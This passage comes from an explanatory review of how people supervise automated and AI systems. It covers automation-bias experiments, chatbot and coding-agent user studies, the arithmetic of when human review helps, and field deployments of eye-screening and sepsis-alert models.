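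Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the life-support experiment, students returned to manual work at the end. Those who had used the two less automated aids had become considerably better at keeping the oxygen level in range, while those who had used the most automated one had become slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues called this evidence weak. In the meta-analysis, this result was scored as a tau of −.816 because one version ranked significantly below two others that tied, and a much larger loss of skill would have given the same value.

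The most influential result was that automation's drawbacks were greatest when it moved from analysing information to choosing actions, roughly the step from telling a doctor that a patient may have heart failure to recommending what to do about it. In the six experiments that compared versions on either side of that step, tau was +.68 for performance while the automation worked and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch. The result is therefore a reasonable warning for designers and a good hypothesis, but not an established law.

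### The dispute over expert operators

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the meta-analysis provided little evidence about real workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four had military personnel do a task outside their expertise. On their own, the four experiments showed no consistent pattern.

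In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported their own experiment, in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised system helped the crews, with more or less automation. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

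Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their best objection is that the fault was in a valve in the plant rather than in the automation. The computerised procedures went on working, and a system that helps people manage faults might well make a faulty valve easier to deal with. They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which was based on operators' judgements of how important various readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure performance during normal operation, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in normal operation and performance during faults. The operators' answers about whether they felt out of touch with the process did follow the lumberjack pattern.

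The remaining objection, that eight crews in each condition might be too few to detect a difference, is fair for the missing effects on workload and failure performance. It does not explain the rise in situation awareness, because a small sample makes real effects hard to find but does not systematically produce effects in the wrong direction. The dispute over that result is about what the questions measured. A sceptic could add that nine experiments, mostly with students, are not many either.

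Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They kept their sceptical conclusion and again warned designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work is lacking. The debate was still going on in 2024.

Neither side disputes that people perform better with automation that works. The nuclear experiment does not cast doubt on the finding that people accept wrong advice they could have caught, because the crews' system gave no wrong advice. Another experiment with experts bears on the distinction between analysing and choosing, although the meta-analysis recorded only its result for working automation. Manzey and colleagues recount that Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. One identified the kind of icing, and the other also recommended a response. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when they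 were right, but pilots did worse with a wrong aid than with none. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended a response, so wrong recommendations can mislead experts as well as students. It is still unclear whether the harm from failure rises steadily with the degree of automation when experienced people run a complex system.

### Drivers of partly automated cars

Unlike the cockpit and control-room experiments, driving research covers a large number of ordinary people supervising automation, on real roads as well as in simulators. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The cars, real or simulated, could steer and control their own speed, but the driver had to keep watching and be ready to take over. The meta-analysis expresses each effect relative to how much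 drivers vary. On this scale, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Vasta and Biondi found that supervising an automated car took about as much mental work as driving it (a difference of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15). But drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, a medium effect of 0.51. The difference between road and simulator studies was not statistically significant. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers who have too little to do look for other activities, but their finding that workload did not fall makes this less convincing. Supervising automation may be both tiring and dull.

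Simulator and road studies differ on side tasks such as using a phone. Drivers did much more of them with automation in simulators (0.76), but on real roads the increase was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. The simulator figure comes from just three samples, and the results on side tasks and workload showed signs of publication bias, meaning that studies finding no difference were probably less likely to be published. Still, people in a simulator cannot really crash, which probably makes them more willing to pick up a phone. The average for real roads may also hide an effect of experience. One road study of 32 drivers found no difference overall, but drivers who already knew the system did more side tasks when it was on.

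These studies mostly observed drivers while the automation was working correctly. They show where drivers' attention went, but not that drivers miss more hazards or respond badly when the car makes a mistake.

### What a simulator can show about today's AI

Researchers probably needed a laboratory to discover that people can look at evidence contradicting an automated aid without taking it in. They had to know the right answer, record every reading a student opened and stop the work at the moment of decision. The result doesn't depend on whether the aid runs on rules or a neural network, so we can reasonably expect the same lapse in someone approving an AI agent's actions one after another.

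The rates measured in these experiments may not match those in real work. Manzey and colleagues note that over-reliance and loss of skill develop over months or years on the job, while an experiment has to compress them into a few hours. They suspect that this made the loss of manual skill look smaller than it would be in practice. Low stakes could instead make the problems look larger, because a student who makes a wrong repair in a simulation harms nobody. Experimenters also have to make failures common enough to study. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and people may behave differently with a tool that fails once in a thousand.

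More importantly, the people in these experiments had reliable information to check against. Skitka's students had gauges that they knew were always right, and the readings in the life-support system clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. AI now supports decisions in fields such as justice, business and healthcare, where full automation is often impractical and a person stays involved, according to a systematic review of automation bias by Conti and Romeo (2025). That person seldom has a similarly reliable source. To check an AI summary of a long case file, someone may have to read the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Even in the life-support system, students with an aid completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and see what happened. The shortfall on the hardest checks was greatest with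 the most automated aid. If people begin to skip checks that take a few extra seconds, they will probably skip many more that take an hour.

One reason to expect AI users to do better than the students is that anyone who has used a chatbot for long has probably caught it in a mistake. Most of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had never seen the aid fail, and seeing a single failure early on made others check more carefully for the rest of the session. But the second failure in the experiment was another wrong diagnosis in the same small system, which had only nine possible faults to learn, whereas a general-purpose model can fail in ways its user has never seen.

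## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

Many AI models can do a whole task without help, so researchers can compare a person using the model with the model alone. The model alone often does better. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, and let a random selection of them consult a language model as well as their usual references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, and the doctors who could consult it gained very little of that advantage.

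### Chatbots and members of the public

The gap was wider when the users were members of the public. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms described in a short text. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and revised each until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

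Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. Three randomly chosen groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses.

When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Probably a little under half of the control group's responses included one.

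Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find out why the models' knowledge often didn't reach users' final answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, largely because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Users also struggled to tell which suggestions were right. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

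The chatbots also made mistakes. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Such an error is hard for users to catch because each saw only one answer.

The figure of 94.9% somewhat overstates the models' ability. They received a complete case written by doctors, while a real patient has to work out what to mention. An answer also counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing an action is a fairer comparison, since everyone had to give exactly one answer. The gap there was about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it was small enough to be due to chance. But neither problem explains why people with a chatbot did no better than people with a search engine, which is the comparison that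 matters to a health service thinking of offering a chatbot.

The usual tests before release would not have revealed any of this. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on a topic where its users scored under 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. This is good evidence for testing systems with real users before release, which is one part of human-centred design. The study didn't test a redesign, so it doesn't show that one would have closed the gap.

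The researchers collected their data in autumn 2024, and current models are much more capable. A chatbot that asked the right questions, as a doctor does, might recover much of the information that users left out. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better scores on medical tests will lead to better results with real users.

### Supervising a coding agent

Unlike a chatbot that gives advice, an AI agent finishes the work before the person looks at it, leaving the person to judge whether it is good. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each complete six short tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task directly into the file. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not catch. In the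 remaining two, an error made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem.

Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before handing the work over, but the researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was hardly any higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking whether they were sure. They readily noticed the visible failures, but the experiment made these very hard to miss, since nobody could finish without passing the checks.

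In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done some checking beyond what the task required. The Billing task shows why such checking was often not enough. The agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or running a sensible test of a cancelled charge would not.

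In 23 cases participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40 they tested something specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. They misread that evidence in 5 cases, much as the students with the simulated life-support system had looked at contradictory readings without taking them in. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and repaired it in 26. Two more repairs came from participants who had not tested anything specific to the defect. Most failures, then, happened because people did not think of the right thing to check.

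More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If larger studies confirm this, organisations cannot expect staff to become good supervisors of agents just by using them often.

Feedback may also help. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had been wrong, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though some of that rise could be due to practice. Participants were still highly confident after missing a defect. A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only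 six people were in the group with the intervening task, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on Billing. The agent was also wrong in four of the six tasks, and few people would keep using an agent that bad. People using a better one would probably check less. On the other hand, one participant put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, and said they would check more on a high-stakes one. Because nobody did the tasks without the agent, the experiment cannot show whether people make more mistakes with it than on their own.

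### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% of them did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors.

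The doctors who could see flawed advice scored significantly lower. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that they averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the other group, and that the errors affected three of the six cases. If the flawed advice made no difference to the other three, it lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 points, twice the overall gap of 11.6.

Not all of that loss is damage from bad advice. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group that worked without AI. If good advice raised a doctor's score on a case by ten points and bad advice lowered it by ten, the trial would show a gap of twenty. The trial also had no group without the course, so we can't tell how much worse untrained doctors would have done. It does show that the AI's errors still affected doctors who had 20 hours of training and were completely free to ignore it.

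Some trials have been more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one where GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks in which information arrived in stages. The paper's own experiment tested an assistant that made suggestions while the doctor was still asking questions in a spoken consultation. Its authors conclude that the value of such tools may depend on both the model and how the tool fits into a doctor's reasoning, though the experiment also showed signs of over-reliance.

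### When a human check helps

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so nearly all used older systems than today's. People with AI did clearly better than people alone. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), a small effect.

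The average result differed by type of task. When the task was to make a decision, the human-AI combination performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination performed 0.19 standard deviations better, but only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks, and a difference that small could be due to chance. One plausible reason for the difference between tasks is that a writer can keep a good paragraph and replace a bad one, while someone deciding between two diagnoses has to choose one.

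The effect also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them gave a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better, but a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better.

Simple arithmetic explains why adding a weaker partner so often hurts. Suppose an AI gives the right answer with probability *a*, and a person reviews every answer. The person corrects a share *d* of the wrong answers, and spoils a share *f* of the right ones by changing them to something wrong. The share of final answers that are right is then

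*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

The first part is the right answers that survive the review and the second is the wrong answers that the person corrects. Compared with the AI alone, the review gains (1 − *a*)*d* and loses *af*. It therefore improves accuracy only if

*d* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

When the AI is right 90% of the time, the person has to correct a share of its errors more than 9 times as large as the share of right answers they spoil. When it is right 99% of the time, the ratio has to be more than 99. The following illustration uses invented figures for a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 3% of right answers:

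| Out of 1,000 answers | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 900 | 990 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 40 | 4 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 27 | about 30 |
| Right after review | 913 | about 964 |

With the same effort, the same reviewer improves the less accurate AI's results and makes the more accurate AI's results considerably worse. Even a reviewer who caught every error made by the 99% accurate system would have to spoil fewer than one in 99 of its correct answers to improve its overall accuracy.

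An experiment with radiologists provides real values for *d* and *f*. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for suspiciousness on the standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The "AI" was right on 70% of those 40, so a radiologist had to beat a ratio of 2.33 to improve on it. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages.

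| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | *d* / *f* | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.98 | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.33 | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 2.57 | 71% |

Only the very experienced radiologists improved on a fictitious product that was wrong almost a third of the time, and only by one point. If the product had been right 90% of the time and these radiologists had behaved the same way, they would have brought accuracy down to 79%. These numbers come from one small experiment with an artificially high error rate, and radiologists often disagree about ratings even without an AI, which inflates *f*. But they show that the arithmetic matters even when the AI is not nearly perfect.

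The formula also leaves things out, most of which favour the reviewer. For example, it treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an uncorrected error does *k* times as much harm as a spoiled right answer, the reviewer needs only *k* × *d* / *f* to exceed *a* / (1 − *a*). The reviewer in the illustration has a *d* / *f* of about 13, so if missing an error were ten times worse than spoiling a right answer, that reviewer would be worth having even with the 99% system. This is often true in medicine, where overruling a correct "all clear" may lead to one unnecessary scan.

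A person can also review only the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose the 99% system attaches a confidence score to each answer, and the 50 least confident answers in every 1,000 contain 8 of the 10 errors. Among those 50, the system is right only 84% of the time, so the ratio to beat falls to 5.25. The same reviewer now does more good than harm while checking a twentieth as many answers. This depends on how well the confidence scores pick out the errors.

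But *d* will probably change as AI improves, because better systems are likely to eliminate obvious errors first, leaving the reviewer with the ones that are hardest to see. Designers hope to raise *d* without raising *f*, for instance by making the AI explain its answers or by making people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's.

### Whether to take the person out

If a reviewer makes an accurate AI less accurate, the obvious conclusion is that the reviewer should go, and some evidence from medicine now supports this. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts. It chooses what to ask about the patient's history and examination, orders tests based on the answers,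 and revises its hypotheses as the results come in.

The main test, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or machine making the diagnosis has to request each piece of information from the Gatekeeper, a language model that has the full case, and decide when to stop and commit to a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the system was right in 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

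A system that is right 83% of the time is right almost five times as often as it is wrong, and a doctor reviewing it would have to beat that ratio. A doctor who substituted their own diagnosis whenever they disagreed would lower accuracy on the difficult cases to 36%. Defenders of full automation can also argue that the fair comparison is with the care patients actually get, since many will never see anyone better than a busy generalist.

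The study is strong evidence that the system can diagnose written cases better than generalists can. It is weaker evidence for removing doctors, because it compared the system alone with doctors alone. It did not test doctors working with the system, so it gives no values for *d* and *f*. As IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, pointed out, the comparison also left out the specialists and multidisciplinary teams who normally handle cases this difficult.

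More worryingly, the system was never tested with real patients. The Gatekeeper answers questions from a written record, so it doesn't forget symptoms or leave out embarrassing details. Members of the public failed to give chatbots complete information, and simulated patients did far better than real ones. A system that asks its own questions should cope better than a chatbot that waits for the user to volunteer information, but how much better is unknown. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients, and that a hospital study was planned.

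People who want to keep a human involved usually appeal to goals, context and responsibility as well as accuracy. The argument from goals is that a correct answer may not settle what to do. Two patients with the same cancer may want different treatments, and an accurate diagnosis won't show which of them would rather avoid surgery. The formula assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as right, which is reasonable for a diagnosis but much less so for a treatment plan. This is a good reason to have a person set the goals, or to have the system ask the patient, but not to have somebody check every answer afterwards.

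A more direct argument for review is that doctors may have context the AI lacks. They may notice that a patient looks much sicker than the record suggests, or know that a local laboratory's results have been unreliable all week. This knowledge raises *d* because it reveals errors the AI could not have avoided. The formula therefore already accounts for it, and whether it makes review worthwhile has to be measured. Doctors who overrule the system because of something they have seen will probably do better than those who do so because they would have guessed differently.

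An AI's accuracy also depends on where it is used, and someone has to notice if it falls. Partly for this reason, Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that researchers should evaluate the clinician and the AI together. The same recommendation may help a doctor think or end the thinking too early, depending on when it appears and how busy the doctor is. He also worries that doctors who hand over their reasoning may lose the ability to reason independently, or never develop it, a hypothesis he proposes to test by measuring how clinicians perform with the AI switched off. If he is right, *d* will fall over the years in any hospital where people only review. That would strengthen the case for preserving practice, but also the case for full automation, since a reviewer who can no longer diagnose is a weak safeguard.

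In the meantime he recommends three properties from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. People should be able to recognise a wrong output, they should be able to correct it without disproportionate effort, and a wrong suggestion should not be able to trigger a serious action by itself. The last property matters most when reviewers are unreliable, because it limits the damage from errors that nobody catches.

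When a patient is harmed, the family and the courts will want someone who can answer for the decision, so a hospital may keep a doctor in the process even if the doctor adds nothing to accuracy. The coding experiment suggests a weakness in this arrangement. Its participants were formally responsible for the code they approved, but some admitted that they did not understand it. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving final approval to the user does not by itself create meaningful responsibility. The person also needs to understand the work well enough to judge it. A doctor who signs off forty AI diagnoses an hour can be blamed for a mistake but has little chance of preventing it.

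None of these arguments requires a person to approve each answer. A hospital could let the system make routine diagnoses alone, have doctors see the cases where it is least confident, and re-examine a random sample of the rest to check whether it is still accurate. The people who decide which cases the system may handle, and who have the authority to withdraw it, would then be responsible. There is already a good case for doing this in tasks where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse.

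For diagnosis, the answer depends on numbers nobody has yet. The planned hospital study could supply some of them if it compared doctors alone, the system alone, and doctors using the system on the same patients, and counted how many of the system's errors the doctors corrected and how many of its right answers they changed to wrong ones.

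## Field studies of AI tools in everyday use

Most experiments on people working with AI give participants a complete case. In a clinic, someone has to get the data into the software and someone has to act on the answer, and either step can fail however accurate the model is. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known account of such failures in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They followed nurses in Thailand who used a Google system to look for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early.

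### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy every year, but had only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, often emailing several weeks' worth at once. Most nurses could tell that an eye looked abnormal but not how severe the disease was. Results could take up to ten weeks. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reported that Google's system identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

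Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics, watched screenings and interviewed nurses. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images without grading them. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain standard, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses found this especially frustrating when they could see nothing wrong with the eye. Some spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that others discouraged patients from joining the study because of the time, cost and travel it might involve.

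The system was working as intended when it rejected these pictures. A blurred or dark patch can hide disease, so refusing to grade the picture is safer than guessing. This caution causes almost no trouble in a laboratory test, where a researcher can set the picture aside, but in the clinics it meant that a patient had to make a journey.

The system also needed the internet. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload and that connections sometimes failed altogether. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had seen only ten in the first two hours, or one every twelve minutes. Uploading one picture of each eye accounts for two or three of those minutes, so outages, retakes and seating patients probably took up much of the rest.

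The researchers dealt with part of the problem without changing the algorithm. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Emma Beede, a user experience researcher at Google, explained that they changed the study's rules so that an eye specialist reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. She wrote that this reduced unnecessary referrals, but gave no figures.

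Besides speed, several nurses wanted to learn from the system and get better at reading images themselves. Others wanted evidence to show to doctors who dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one said. An accuracy test could not have revealed this use, which might be risky, since a nurse who values the system for agreeing with her may be less likely to look for its mistakes. Beede also described a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

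The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many patients were better or worse off than under the old arrangement. Google employees were also studying Google's product, though this is less worrying than usual because so many of the findings were unflattering. The study is convincing evidence that a tool can score well on tests and still have serious problems in practice.

### What became of AI eye screening

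The Thai clinics that people often cite as a failure of medical AI were only partly one, because the model's diagnoses were accurate there. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues reported on 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retinal specialists who checked the same images, and the two were about equally accurate for patients without sight-threatening disease. Since specialists read every image as a precaution, the study did not test whether the system could save them work.

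Rejected images remained a problem in the Thai programme. The review of eye-screening AI in Retinal Physician puts their share at 8% to 39%, a range that presumably reflects differences between sites. If so, the same model could be nearly useless in some clinics while causing only minor trouble in others.

Google went on to license the model to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years (*How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*). By March 2026 the model had supported more than a million screenings (Hassidim and Chou, *Google Research at The Check Up*, 2026). These figures are Google's own, and they measure screenings rather than people whose sight was saved. A randomised trial in Tanzania provides better evidence that such tools help. AI-supported screening nearly doubled the share of people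 with referable disease who reached a specialist within eight weeks (LSHTM, *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*, 2026).

The practical obstacles could be overcome, but solving them in one country did not solve them elsewhere. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes a pilot that took mobile cameras to seven primary care practices in Pacific communities and trained lay health workers to use them. Six years after the Thai study, the pilot had the same problem with images too poor for the AI, and some patients might have had to come back for another session. Staff needed several weeks of on-site support before they felt confident.

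The pilot also had problems that nobody could have learned about in Thailand. Local computer systems could not share images with other parts of the health service. Graders worked on paper and used a scale found only in New Zealand, which most AI products do not follow. Even a tool developed with New Zealand data raised concerns about how it handled differences in retinal pigmentation, an important issue for a programme meant for Pacific patients. Dobson and colleagues think a full-scale launch without the pilot would probably have failed. They also note that other digital technologies have met similar difficulties, so these problems are only partly specific to AI.

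Uptake elsewhere has been slow too. Jin and Grzybowski (2026), in *AI: From Hype to Real-World Clinical Value*, call diabetic eye screening the clearest success of AI in their specialty, yet say that its use in the United States is still low relative to the number of eligible patients. They blame reimbursement and referral arrangements as well as workflow. A clinic that cannot get paid for using a tool may not use it, even if it suits the nurses well.

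### Sepsis alerts and the arithmetic of false alarms

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. About one alert in eight was correct.

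In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, although Epic had released a successor in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the successor on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It performed better than the original at every site and on every measure, but still produced many false alarms.

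A formula generalises the earlier comparison between a specialist clinic and a general practice. Prevalence, *p*, is the share of patients who have the condition. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of those patients for whom the model raises an alert, and specificity, *c*, is the share of everyone else for whom it correctly stays silent. Among 1,000 patients there will be 1,000*ps* correct alerts and 1,000(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) false ones. The number of alerts for each case caught is therefore

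1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) / (*ps*)

At Oregon Health & Science University, 64 patients in 1,000 had sepsis. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases, or 38 of the 64 in Oregon. It also gave false alerts for 12% of the other 936 patients, or 112 people. Staff would have to check about 150 patients to find 38 cases, or 3.9 patients per case. The table gives the same calculation for all four sites, with small errors because the published percentages are rounded.

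| Per 1,000 patients | With sepsis | Caught | False alerts | Alerts per case caught | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 41 | 25 | 163 | 7.6 | 0.82 |
| Oregon | 64 | 38 | 112 | 3.9 | 0.85 |
| Emory (Georgia) | 35 | 21 | 58 | 3.8 | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 18 | 11 | 39 | 4.6 | 0.92 |

The last column shows the AUROC, the figure that developers usually advertise. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC of the four, but its staff would face more alerts per case than staff in Oregon, where the AUROC is much lower.

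This happens because the ranking score compares one patient with sepsis to one without, so it doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had about 55 patients without sepsis for every patient with it, and Oregon had about 15. If the Oregon model kept the same sensitivity and specificity among MetroHealth's patients, it would raise about 12 alerts per case instead of 3.9, but its ranking score would stay the same.

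Easy comparisons can also inflate the score. Ranking a feverish patient above someone with a sprained ankle raises a model's score, but doctors don't need help with that. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in New England, before deciding whether to show it to clinicians. Its ranking score was 0.89 across all patients, but 68% of them were emergency patients who went home. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted, where telling sepsis from other serious illness is difficult and useful, the score was 0.75. At one plausible threshold, the model caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 patients for each case it caught.

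These figures count each patient only once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a week-long stay generates hundreds of scores, any of which could be a false alarm. Wong and colleagues therefore also measured how often a high score was followed by sepsis within four hours. This happened between one time in 24 and one time in 69, depending on the hospital.

Whether that is too many depends on how much work a check takes and what it adds. Checking eight patients to find one with sepsis would be worthwhile if each check took a minute and nobody had yet noticed the illness. In the Michigan test of the original version, though, only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly. It flagged 6,971 patients in all, or 38 for every one whose treatment the alert might have sped up. The successor looks more useful in this respect. When it was right,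 it typically crossed the alert threshold between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered the first antibiotic, culture or lactate test for sepsis. The data don't show whether earlier alerts led to earlier treatment.

### Poor modelling and poor design

Much of what was wrong with Epic's original version was in the model itself. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explained that Epic's developers had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Wong and colleagues add that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the model was partly predicting what the doctor had just decided. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the model's median warning time in two county emergency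 departments in Houston was zero minutes.

The successor shows that better modelling alone can remove almost half the alerts, with no change to the screen or the nurses' routine. Wong and colleagues calculated both versions' scores for the same patients. With each set to catch 60% of cases, the original would have raised roughly 7 to 14 alerts per case caught and the successor 4 to 8. Retinal Physician describes an English evaluation of eight commercial eye-screening products, in which the share of healthy eyes wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. Even years of user research would not fix the product with the highest rate.

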